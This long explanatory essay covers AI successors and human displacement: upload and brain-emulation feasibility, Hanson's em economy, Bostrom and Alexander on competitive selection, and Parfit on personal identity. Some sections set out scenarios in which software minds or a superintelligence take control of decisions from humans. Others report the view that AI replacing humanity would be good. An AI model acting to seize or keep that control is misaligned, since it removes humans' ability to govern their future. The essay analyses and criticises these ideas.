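# AI successors and human decision-making: whether displacement is desirable or tolerable, and the case for staying recognisably human

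## What is being asked, and about which successors

Humans make nearly all the large decisions on Earth today, from whether to fight a war to which forests to leave standing. Some philosophers, engineers and heads of AI companies expect that minds unlike present-day humans will come to make most of the decisions that shape the long-term future, either because people alter themselves radically or because they build machines that outperform humans. Writers have discussed this possibility since the 1860s, and by late 2026 it was a matter of public dispute.

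A *successor* is a mind, or a population of minds, that takes over humanity's role in deciding what happens. *Displacement* is humanity's loss of that role, and *replacement* is displacement that ends with no humans left. *Successionism*, a new and disputed term, is the view that displacement or replacement by AI would be good, or at least acceptable. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that focusing on people who want AI systems to inherit the world obscures a group who want to become the successors themselves.

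Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a short argument in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* for how the deciding role could pass from humans to software minds. People can copy software and run it at different speeds. If software minds could do what people do, they would soon outnumber and out-produce biological humans and become the main political and military powers. They would then probably determine how biological humans live. Karnofsky believes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, but this argument depends only on the software minds' numbers and productivity.

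Many versions of the prediction involve *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system far better than the most capable people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. *Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers, its users or humanity want. Those groups can want different things, so a system may be aligned with its maker and nobody else. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, such as a dog, whose interest in not being kicked counts whatever its owner thinks. None of these properties guarantees another. A superintelligence could serve human aims or ignore them, and in either case it might or might not be a moral patient.

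### Three kinds of successor, and how close each is

An *expanded human* is a person whose mind has grown far beyond the present human range through biological change or through machinery joined to the brain. Nobody fits that description yet. The closest machinery so far is the brain implant, and its best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Neuralink's device reads neural activity through flexible electrode threads, and software translates the activity associated with intended movements into computer commands. Vance reported in *The Merge* that the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought. In November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting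 Computer Chips in Human Brain* that there had been more than 30 participants by then.

The implant gives people with paralysis another way to use a computer. It does not restore movement or improve memory or reasoning. Musk nonetheless hopes that humans and machines will eventually merge. In a passage that Torres quotes, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a century of medical progress compressed into a few years might bring ways to raise human intelligence. He expects AI to drive that progress, which means capable AI systems would come before expanded humans.

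An *upload*, also called an "emulation" or "em", is a software mind that copies the structure and working of a particular human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the technology, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The survey's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent a plausible answer, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

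To build an emulation, researchers have to record neurons firing in a living brain, then preserve and slice a dead one to trace its wiring, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. They need the recordings because the wiring shows which neurons connect but does not by itself show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the figure was roughly 50 percent.

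Wiring maps have advanced further, though complete ones exist only for the worm and the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest so far in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The largest human sample mapped at the level of individual connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

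Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. The model was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections a real one has, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

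A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily an observer can mistake a partial simulation of an animal for an upload of it. The chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", with a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the method. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's brain. The program runs that model for 15 milliseconds, reads a few output neurons and passes their signals to a simulated body. The body's movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. The company acknowledged that learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, and that its staff had set some of the links between brain and body by hand.

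The rebuttal in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* is that the body's controllers could already make it walk and groom, so a script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. In *The digital sphinx*, other researchers connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the link between them to reproduce the leg movements of walking. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy. This will matter more if the copy is supposed to be a person, since language models can already talk like one.

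Schons, who led the survey project, thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human brain rather than an upload of a particular person.

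A *native AI mind* is an artificial mind that people build or train from scratch, without copying any person. The technology for this is already in use. By the end of 2026, AI systems were finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The design of these systems borrows little from the anatomy of the brain. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

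This makes native AI minds the most likely of the three to arrive first, and perhaps the only ones able to compete on cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) roughly estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and require 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. It concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to match purpose-built AI for intellectual work. It also estimates that producing the first emulation would take at least about a year, even with superintelligent help, because growing neurons, testing on mice and scanning tissue take months. Karnofsky is more hopeful about the date, and thinks that advanced AI could speed up science enough to bring digital people within a few decades. Both accounts still put capable AI before uploads, so people who hope to become successors themselves may find native AI minds already in a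 strong position by the time uploading is possible.

The categories overlap in one case. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky allows for "digital people" with human-level skill and moral standing whom designers create without copying any brain. Such a being is a native AI mind by origin, even if it is easier to imagine as a person.

### Losing the deciding role, and ceasing to exist

Much of the alarm and reassurance about AI successors concerns whether humans will survive, which is a separate question from whether they will keep control. A participant in the discussion of the forum essay *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes two levels of success: "humanity gets to live, and humanity keeps control of the ...". An AI with only a little kindness towards people might let them live but keep control of the future for itself.

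| Outcome | Who decides | What becomes of biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide | People much like those alive now, perhaps using AI as a tool | They live on and keep control |
| Humans survive but do not decide | Successors of any kind | They live on under terms that others set |
| Humans become the successors | Uploads or expanded humans who began as ordinary people | Many change form; any who refuse may live on without deciding |
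| Humans are gone | Successors of any kind | None remain |

If humans themselves become the successors, whether they have been displaced depends on whether someone altered that much is still the same person, and still human. If so, humanity has changed form but still makes the decisions. If not, the outcome differs from extinction mainly in how humans disappeared.

Life without control might be comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares it to living under the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without taking away their choices. On this view, a superintelligence could shape the world and still leave weaker minds to make their own decisions. But unlike physics, a superintelligence could have aims and change the rules it sets.

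Torres distinguishes the "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary humans should live side by side, from the "replacement view", on which the new species should supplant the old. Torres considers lasting coexistence implausible in practice, because humans would be useless to their successors while still consuming resources. *Sanctuary for Humans* offers a partial answer. It proposes permanently reserving the Earth or the solar system for the people now alive, which is one star system out of perhaps a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). That share is so small that scarcity alone gives successors little reason to remove anyone. But they would still have to care enough to give it up, and to go on caring for as long as the promise was supposed to hold. The survival of humans who have lost control therefore depends on the successors' aims, which is why alignment matters even to someone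 who has accepted displacement.

### Inevitable, tolerable, desirable

People who expect displacement often come to approve of it, or at least to resign themselves to it. But a person can hold any one of these three claims without the others: that displacement will happen, that it is desirable, and that it is tolerable.

The claim that displacement is *inevitable* is a forecast, so it has to be supported by facts about competition, technology and the ability of governments and companies to act together to hold back. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes close to this claim when he argues, according to Torres, that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. He takes superintelligence to be coming anyway.

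Displacement is *tolerable* if people could reasonably accept it, even if they would have preferred to stay in charge. This depends on how people are treated: whether anyone now alive would die or suffer, whether people had agreed to the change, and whether they could reverse it. Someone might tolerate displacement by uploads of willing volunteers but not by an AI that one company controlled.

The *desirable* claim is the most ambitious: the future would go better with successors in charge than with humans. The successionists whom the journalist Sigal Samuel described for Vox, in a passage Torres quotes, make this claim. They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and possibly its moral superior, and think it wrong to hold AI back even if humans die out. Defending this position requires a theory of what makes a future good. It usually also requires the successors to be moral patients, because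 much of the supposed gain would vanish if nothing they did or underwent mattered to them.

Anyone who thinks displacement is desirable must also think it is tolerable, but whether it is inevitable is a separate question. A forecast that humans will lose control does not show that they should welcome the loss, and reasons to welcome it would not make it inevitable.

*Sanctuary for Humans* argues that people are unlikely to reason well about a future without them while their own lives depend on the answer, and that a guaranteed refuge would let them think more clearly. It concedes that whoever shapes the future might be eager to get rid of humans for no good reason. A guaranteed refuge could also make a bad decision easier to accept.

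### What "recognisably human" could mean

Those who want humanity to stay as it is need to say what must stay. "Recognisably human" can refer to a body that hungers, ages and dies; to character, meaning the temperament and habits by which friends know one another; to values; or to a way of life built around families, work and places. Nearly everyone who has ever lived has had all of these together, so people have had little reason to ask which one mattered.

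Successors would have some human characteristics without others. In Karnofsky's scenario on Cold Takes, digital people hold jobs, marry and raise children, which preserves much of the human way of life without the biological body. They also copy themselves, run at different speeds and change their virtual bodies at will, and after a few generations their lives might look very strange. An expanded human could keep the biological body but, with enough new capacity, lose interest in everything they used to do. A native AI mind might share many human values because it learned from human writing, but it would never have had a body or a childhood.

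Character may be harder to preserve than it sounds, because most current brain models leave out the rules by which connections between neurons change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that an upload with slightly wrong rules might still think coherently, but its moods, learning and personality could drift from the original's, much as a person's can under long-term medication. Friends who recognised the upload at first might become less sure over time.

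People in a permanent sanctuary could keep their bodies, characters, values and most of their customs but have no say over anything beyond its border. Some would consider this a fully human life, and perhaps a better one than most people have now. Others think that governing one's own future is part of a human way of life, and that the inhabitants would have lost that part however well they lived.

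## Machine heirs and the argument from competition, 1863–2016

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, forecast that people might live comfortably under machines, with no say over the future. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius, applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to tools. Butler argued that people keep the machines that serve them best and abandon the others, so usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for animals. The pocket watch had descended in this way from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were also gaining the power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would be to them what intellect is to people. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

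Butler expected the successors to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly because machines need humans to build, feed and repair them. He admitted that this need might end if machines ever learned to reproduce, which seemed remote in the age of steam. Yet later in the letter he demands the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. Butler was half joking, and he later reused the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), but he raises the serious point that domesticated humans are safe only while machines need them.

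In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal expected the successors to be altered humans. He gave roughly even odds that humanity would transform itself into one or more new species, and left open whether everyone would change or only some. In a split, perhaps a tenth of the population, scientists and people who thought like them, would replace most of their bodies with machinery and move into space. The rest would keep the Earth, which might become "a human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants did not know they were in one. Bernal thought a split was unlikely for the time being, because science needed recruits from the whole population and scientists felt loyal to the rest of humanity. He expected both obstacles to weaken, and thought that by the time ordinary people noticed something terrifying had happened, they would be unable to stop it. He also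 considered a harsher outcome, in which there was no room for both groups and the altered humans reduced the numbers of the others.

### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would stop needing people. Humans inherit both genes and culture, he reasoned, and culture once existed almost entirely in human brains. Writing, printing and computers now hold much of it, and machines increasingly help maintain and extend it. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without humans, which Moravec called a new "genetic takeover".

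Biology loses the competition with machines because it changes slowly. A useful invention can spread around the world within one lifetime, while a useful gene needs many generations. Death also destroys most of what a person has learned, though their genes live on in relatives. A machine mind could keep what it had learned and go on revising itself.

Moravec thought people should welcome a takeover by machines, which he called humanity's "artificial progeny". But he also called them a new kind of competition, and his account of the takeover applies equally to a competitor that nobody had any reason to love. Parents who give way to their children usually expect them to share some of what they cared about. Moravec's argument shows that machines could carry on human culture, but not which parts they would keep, and machines able to redesign themselves could discard any of it.

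Moravec's forecasts were specific enough to check. Kirkus Reviews quoted his belief in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) predicted that robots would develop roughly as animals had evolved. The best robots of the day resembled simple invertebrates, a thousandfold increase in computer power would allow the abilities of a reptile, and robots that learned like mammals would follow over the next half century. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) still expected humanlike competence in forty years, but conceded one large failure: nobody had managed to sell a mobile robot that was useful around the house. His date for human-level intelligence now looks cautious, if anything, but he was wrong about the order. AI systems reached their present level largely by learning from human writing, without first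 acquiring the skills of simpler animals.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, took up Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and explained more fully why biology could not keep up. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) wrote that medicine had raised the average lifespan for centuries without raising the maximum, which stayed near 115 years. Cells make too many kinds of random mistakes for any simple repair mechanism to catch. To fix larger damage, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where, much as a computer keeps spare copies of its critical programs. Minsky thought evolution was unlikely to produce such a catalogue, because error correction that thorough would stop mutation and leave a species unable to adapt.

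He also thought the brain was close to its limits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people tried to remember text, pictures, music and nonsense syllables, and found nobody who could learn and retain more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, a person who spent twelve hours a day learning for a hundred years would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Memorising Shakespeare's complete works would take at least four years. Electronic components switch millions of times faster than brain cells. A mind built from them might think a million times faster than a person, so half a minute would seem to it almost as long as a year.

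Minsky answered the question in his title, "Yes, but they will be our children." He proposed replacing the body and then the brain, part by part, until nothing biological remained. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us", although this reasoning depends on whether the being at the end of the process is still the person who began it.

These figures support a narrower conclusion than Minsky drew. Landauer measured deliberate recall, Minsky conceded that the experiments do not much resemble ordinary life, and a person's judgement depends on more than how many bits they can store. The figures do make it likely that unaltered people would be slow and forgetful beside machine minds, but being slower is harmless unless the two are competing. When Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives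 were already long enough. Many people would presumably turn down a new brain, and the argument from competition concerns what happens to them when others accept one.

### Copying, speed and wages

The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, assumed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that engineers would learn to copy brains before they learned to design minds. Copying a brain piece by piece requires no understanding of how the whole produces thought, just as programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works.

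Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her house, her spouse or her job, but would already be a qualified lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and she would accept life as a copy on $30,000, out of which the copy would also repay the loan for its hardware. New copies are then worth making until the wage has fallen to about $30,000. Lawyers unwilling to live on that have to leave the profession. There are more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction are copies of her.

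Even if most uploads find this repellent, a small minority who accept the reasoning are enough to drive wages down, provided they are too numerous to collude. Wages fall later in professions where no upload has experience, as lenders pay for copies to train. Hanson expected some jobs to hold out longer. Janitors would be safer than programmers because early uploads would have clumsy bodies, and a thousand copies of one person might be poor at work that needs a variety of ideas.

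Wages could stop falling if uploads refused to make copies who would live so badly, or they might fall to subsistence, the least a worker needs to pay for the hardware and upkeep the work requires. Hanson expected subsistence because he expected values to change. The uploads who multiplied would be those who were willing to work for little and valued life even when it was hard. Lenders would look for such uploads because they would be the most likely to repay. Copies also inherit values far more exactly than children do, so selection could work quickly.

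In the long run, this kind of selection would favour uploads who invest in copies, training and rest exactly as far as each one pays. An upload who made copies recklessly would have many poor descendants and a shrinking share of total wealth. Hanson expected the winners to give up luxuries that did not make them more productive, and to stop having children, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a baby. If a copy ran out of money and lost its hardware, the others might regard its death as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party because they were drunk.

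Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this to describe a whole society. Most of its inhabitants are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They live in dense, hot cities, typically run about a thousand times faster than a human, and often create short-lived copies to do a few hours' work. Ordinary humans live elsewhere, mostly on income from investments in the em economy. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but its typical inhabitants would experience a thousand years or more.

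Running speed matters as much as numbers. Take 10 billion humans at normal speed and 100 million uploads at 1,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year:

- the humans do 10 billion years of thinking;
- the uploads do 100 million × 1,000 = 100 billion years of thinking;
- the human share is 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9 percent.

Humans are still 99 percent of the population in this example. Ten million uploads, one for every thousand people, would be enough to match all human thought.

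The result depends on cheap computing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulation would cost at least $20,000 an hour. At $20,000, the 100 million uploads would cost more than 100,000 times the world's present annual output, if cost rises in proportion to speed. The calculation also counts every hour of thought as equally useful, but thinking faster would not speed up some work, such as experiments that have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

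Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI built from scratch now looks wrong. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, he explained why he expected AI built from scratch to take so long. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration, which implies a total of two to four centuries. Extrapolating from past progress misses any later acceleration, and AI progress has since sped up sharply.

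Much of the economics still applies to native AI minds. Their owners can copy a trained system immediately and keep adding copies until the price of the work falls close to the cost of the computing. The argument about values applies less well, because an AI system has no human starting point from which to drift, and its makers can try to choose its values each time they train a new one. It also doesn't need to find its life worth living before someone copies it. Hanson thought the two cases would differ for humans too, because people who owned loyal human-level AI systems would have little reason to work, much like slave owners. In both cases, he advised people to own something other than the ability to earn a wage.

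### How a small advantage becomes a majority

Competition over wages is only one way that one kind of mind could displace another. The general argument depends on three conditions: some minds grow in number or wealth faster than others, their descendants or copies keep the trait that makes them grow faster, and the difference in growth rates lasts. If all three hold, the faster-growing group eventually owns almost everything, even if it starts out tiny.

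Suppose unmodified people start with 99 percent of the world's wealth and theirs grows at 3 percent a year, while people with modified minds start with 1 percent and theirs grows at 10 percent. Both rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment and not once a year. The 3 percent is close to how fast the world economy grew over roughly three decades, according to Bostrom (2009); the 10 percent is only an illustration. Let U and M be the starting shares of the unmodified and the modified, and let g and h be the growth rates of the modified and the unmodified. The share held by the modified after t years is

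share = 1 / (1 + (U/M) × e^(−(g − h)t))

They reach half when the two groups are equal, which happens at

t = ln(U/M) / (g − h) = ln(99) / 0.07 ≈ 66 years.

The starting share matters much less than the gap in growth rates. If the modified began with one millionth of the wealth instead of one hundredth, they would need about 197 years instead of 66, three times as long for a start ten thousand times smaller. If they began with one hundredth but the gap were one percentage point instead of seven, they would need about 460 years.

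The unmodified also get richer throughout. After 66 years they own about seven times as much as at the start, and nobody has taken anything from them. They would lose only relative position, which might matter very little if they wanted food, medicine and houses, but a great deal if they wanted land, which is in fixed supply, or influence over decisions that go to the highest bidder.

### What selection removes

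In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would be left of the winners of evolutionary competition. He argued that evolution produces whatever reproduces and does not tend to produce better or more worthwhile beings. He described two ways this could go badly even while technology and intelligence kept advancing.

In one scenario, uploads hand over parts of their thinking to specialised software. A mind that does its own arithmetic is slower than one that buys the answer, and the same may become true of planning, memory and judgement. Each replacement makes business sense, but after enough of them the economy consists of modules that trade with one another and no longer form whole minds. If consciousness requires the older, integrated arrangement, a rich and technologically advanced civilisation could continue with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

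In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds remain conscious but lose whatever makes their lives good. People joke, dance, make music, play games and talk for pleasure. These habits may have helped our ancestors, for instance by showing potential mates or allies that a person was clever and healthy enough to spend time and energy on them. Minds that could inspect one another's abilities directly would not need such displays. The fittest life might then be continuous, repetitive work, and minds that still spent time on music would slowly be outcompeted.

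People's appetite for leisure and small families does not show that this could not happen. Bostrom points out that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium. Their present reproductive instincts do not maximise the number of descendants, and biological evolution needs many generations to change them. Hanson made the same observation about falling birth rates, which he called temporary. In both accounts, people are free from selection for now because technology has changed faster than genes can. Software minds that copied themselves would remove that delay.

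Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the argument famous in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The essay takes its name from the god of child sacrifice, by way of an Allen Ginsberg poem, and uses it for any system that harms everyone in it and that no one in it can stop. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen examples, including fish farmers who share a lake. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply, repeats the numbers from the fish farming example. A thousand farms each earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so all the profit disappears. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm makes $700. A farmer who then switches his off makes $999 and leaves the others with $699. Switching off saves him $300 and costs him $1 whatever the others do, so if all the farmers are purely selfish, they all switch off and end up with nothing.

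Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and overpopulated islands. Competition rewards one thing, someone gets more of it by giving up something else they value, and the others have to do the same or lose. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position, but without what they gave up. He thought spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and deliberate coordination had so far kept this from reaching its extreme. Technology could weaken several of these at once, for example by removing the need for workers who sleep or for human customers.

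Bostrom's remedy was a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent rivals from arising. It could be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could allow great variety beneath it. It would work by changing incentives. In the growth example, a tax that cut the growth rate of modified minds' wealth by seven percentage points would keep their share at its starting level forever, without banning anything. Alexander's version was a "gardener", a superintelligence with human values that would restrain competition wherever it destroyed what people care about.

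Any singleton strong enough to do this would also be strong enough to do harm, and no outside power could correct it. If it were a government of people, the competition might continue within it, since rulers need the support of generals and officials with their own aims. If it were a machine, humans would have handed over decision-making to avoid losing it to competition. They might have good reason to prefer that, but only if the machine's aims were right at the start and stayed right.

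### From thinking time to authority

A population can do 91 percent of the thinking without making 91 percent of the decisions. A company's owner may spend an hour a year on it and still have the power to dismiss a manager who thinks about nothing else. Ministers direct officials who far outnumber them. If each person had one vote, the humans in the first example would have 99 percent of the votes, however fast the uploads ran.

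Owning property can also allow slower people to be as rich as faster ones. The growth calculation assumes that unmodified people earn only 3 percent. If they could buy shares in the businesses of the modified, they would earn part of the 10 percent, and the gap would narrow or close. Hanson relied on such ownership to keep ordinary humans prosperous, and later writers examined it along with several other protections.

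These barriers depend on someone keeping the rules. Uploads can copy themselves, so if every human and upload had one vote, humans would keep their majority only until there were more than 10 billion uploads. Hanson expected voting rules to need substantial changes but did not say what should replace them. Speed is another problem for human control. A week of debate in a human parliament is about nineteen years for a mind running a thousand times faster, and in that time the faster minds could draft every option and anticipate every objection. The parliament would still have the legal power to decide, but its actual control would depend on whether it could understand the choices and refuse them all. Successors that do much of the thinking therefore have opportunities for influence, and institutions determine how much of that influence becomes authority.

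The selection argument also fails if descendants do not keep the trait. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century, as the kind of minority that could come to dominate the population. But a group whose couples have ten children each will not grow if eight of every ten leave it. Similarly, in the growth example, if 5 percent of modified people returned to the unmodified group every year, taking their wealth with them, the modified share would level off at about 29 percent and never reach half. At 7 percent or more, it would shrink towards zero. Uploads are less likely to lose the trait, since copying preserves a mind so exactly, but even copies age, learn and change their views.

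The advantage must also last. If the modified grew at 10 percent for thirty years and slowed to 3 percent, their share would then stay just under 8 percent. Growth advantages in real economies often end that way, because rivals imitate what works or a resource runs short.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* gives several reasons to expect competition to be milder than Alexander feared. Most real dilemmas repeat, so people can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and they also care about their families and friends. The world has already escaped one competitive trap. Since the Industrial Revolution, output has grown faster than population, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement. Rival companies sometimes merge instead of fighting to the end, as the payment firms PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000 after an exhausting race. People can also foresee dangers, such as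 a meteorite strike, and prepare for them, which evolution cannot do.

The examples from business and family life show that destructive competition can be avoided, but they are weaker evidence about software minds. As Hanson himself argues, the escape from the Malthusian trap depended on humans having children slowly. Minds that can be copied in minutes would not have that protection. Cooperation in repeated games works when the players are few or can identify a cheat, and it becomes harder when a cheat can make a million copies of itself before anyone responds. The reply allows for this when it discusses Alexander's island of rats. It says that some rats could fence off plots and limit their own numbers, and that their gardens would survive "as long as rats respect rights".

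### Hanson's defence of the em world

Hanson argued that an upload economy could leave almost everyone better off even as wages fell. He also argued that people should accept it, or at worst tax it, rather than try to prevent or delay it.

Hanson argued that ordinary humans' wages would fall while total wealth rose. Someone who owned a varied set of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, would gain more from those assets than they lost in pay, and "could stop working, yet get richer and richer." People who did not want to be copied would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", a declining fraction of a much larger world. He argued that uploads would be poor by choice, and compared an upload who prefers ten poor copies to one rich self with a couple who give up an easy life to have children.

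He thought bans would fail unless the whole world enforced them, and that delay would do harm. Computers would keep improving while uploading waited, so the first uploads would run faster and be cheaper to copy. The change would then be more sudden, and copies of a few dozen early uploads might fill almost every job. On rebellion, he observed that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, because the two groups live and work together and nobody knows which group would be next. Uploads who could trade with, lend to and live alongside humans would have similar reasons to keep the peace. Treating them as property or confining them to space would make violence more likely.

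Hanson says only that total wealth *could* make each person better off. Someone with no savings has nothing to replace lost wages, and Hanson notes that people may fail to diversify and then demand that politicians repair the damage. He recommends taxing uploads and giving the money to the losers, but admits that political systems often miss bargains that would benefit everybody. Because each upload copy is poor, the tax would also take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, which is hard to justify if uploads are moral patients. His case against delay weakens too, since he wants financial institutions that did not exist when he wrote, such as markets where people can sell fractions of their future wages, and a delay could be used to build them.

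The comparison with short people assumes groups of roughly equal ability, but uploads, unlike short people, might be able to double their numbers in a week or do ten years of planning in five days. Integration might still be the best policy, but it protects humans only while uploads gain something from sharing institutions with them. This is close to the dependence that Butler relied on in 1863.

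The appeal to choice is harder to assess. When the lawyer agrees to a copy, the copy remembers agreeing, so she is not imposing her values on a stranger. But lenders and markets select the people who flourish in this economy for their willingness to live on very little. Their approval of their lives is partly a result of that selection, so it is weaker evidence that those lives are good than an ordinary person's approval would be. Some uploads would not have agreed to anything. Hanson warns that a single stolen copy could become millions of slaves, and that torturing an upload would leave no physical trace.

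A defender can answer that every generation finds its successors' lives unattractive, a point Hanson makes at length in *The Age of Em*. Bernal doubted in 1929 that an educated Athenian would have seen modern civilisation as a worthy result of his efforts, and thought that people who achieve what they want become different and then want something else. This is a good reason to distrust a first reaction of disgust, but it cannot show that every change is acceptable, because the same argument could be used to excuse a future of continuous drudgery or one with no conscious minds.

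Alexander's objection concerns that last possibility. His *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* praises Hanson highly, but asks what would happen if the process went further than the book takes it. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first the inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and a parent buys the car to drive a child to football practice. Then software replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and an algorithm replaces the chief executive, each time because it is more profitable. Finally the shareholders are other automated companies, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories, and the economy keeps growing with no one left to benefit from it.

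Hanson's ems have friends, lovers, jokes and grievances, because they are copies of people and nobody knows how to take them apart. But he thought this would last only until engineers understood minds well enough to merge them, split them or build better ones from scratch. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would then end, and that it was particularly hard to see what came next.

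## Whether a transformed person is still the same person, 1984–2014

Minsky, who wanted people to replace their brains part by part, assumed that whoever began the process would still exist at the end. If he was wrong, people who turn themselves into uploads or expanded humans die along the way, and the future is left to different people who remember being them. Since John Locke tied identity to memory in the seventeenth century, philosophers have argued about what makes someone the same person over time. The modern debate about copied and altered minds mostly starts from a 1984 book by the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

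### The teletransporter and the combined spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines travelling to Mars by machine. When he presses a button, a scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in his body, destroys the body and sends the record by radio. A machine on Mars then builds an identical body out of new matter. The man who wakes up remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and a replica takes his place.

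On a later trip, a new scanner does not destroy his body but damages his heart, and he will die within days. He can talk to the replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. The replica now seems obviously to be someone else, because he feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. Yet the machine made this replica in the same way as all the earlier ones.

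"The same person" can refer to two kinds of identity. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*, and still be two balls. If somebody paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball, which is *numerical identity*. People who ask whether they will survive are asking about numerical identity, which an exact likeness is not enough to establish.

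One view is that a person survives only if enough of their brain does. Another is that survival depends on psychological links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. Parfit distinguishes *connectedness* from *continuity*. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or carrying out last week's plan, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Connectedness over a day is strong if it includes at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. A woman of sixty may have few direct links to herself at ten and still be continuous with that child, because each day in between was strongly connected to the one before.

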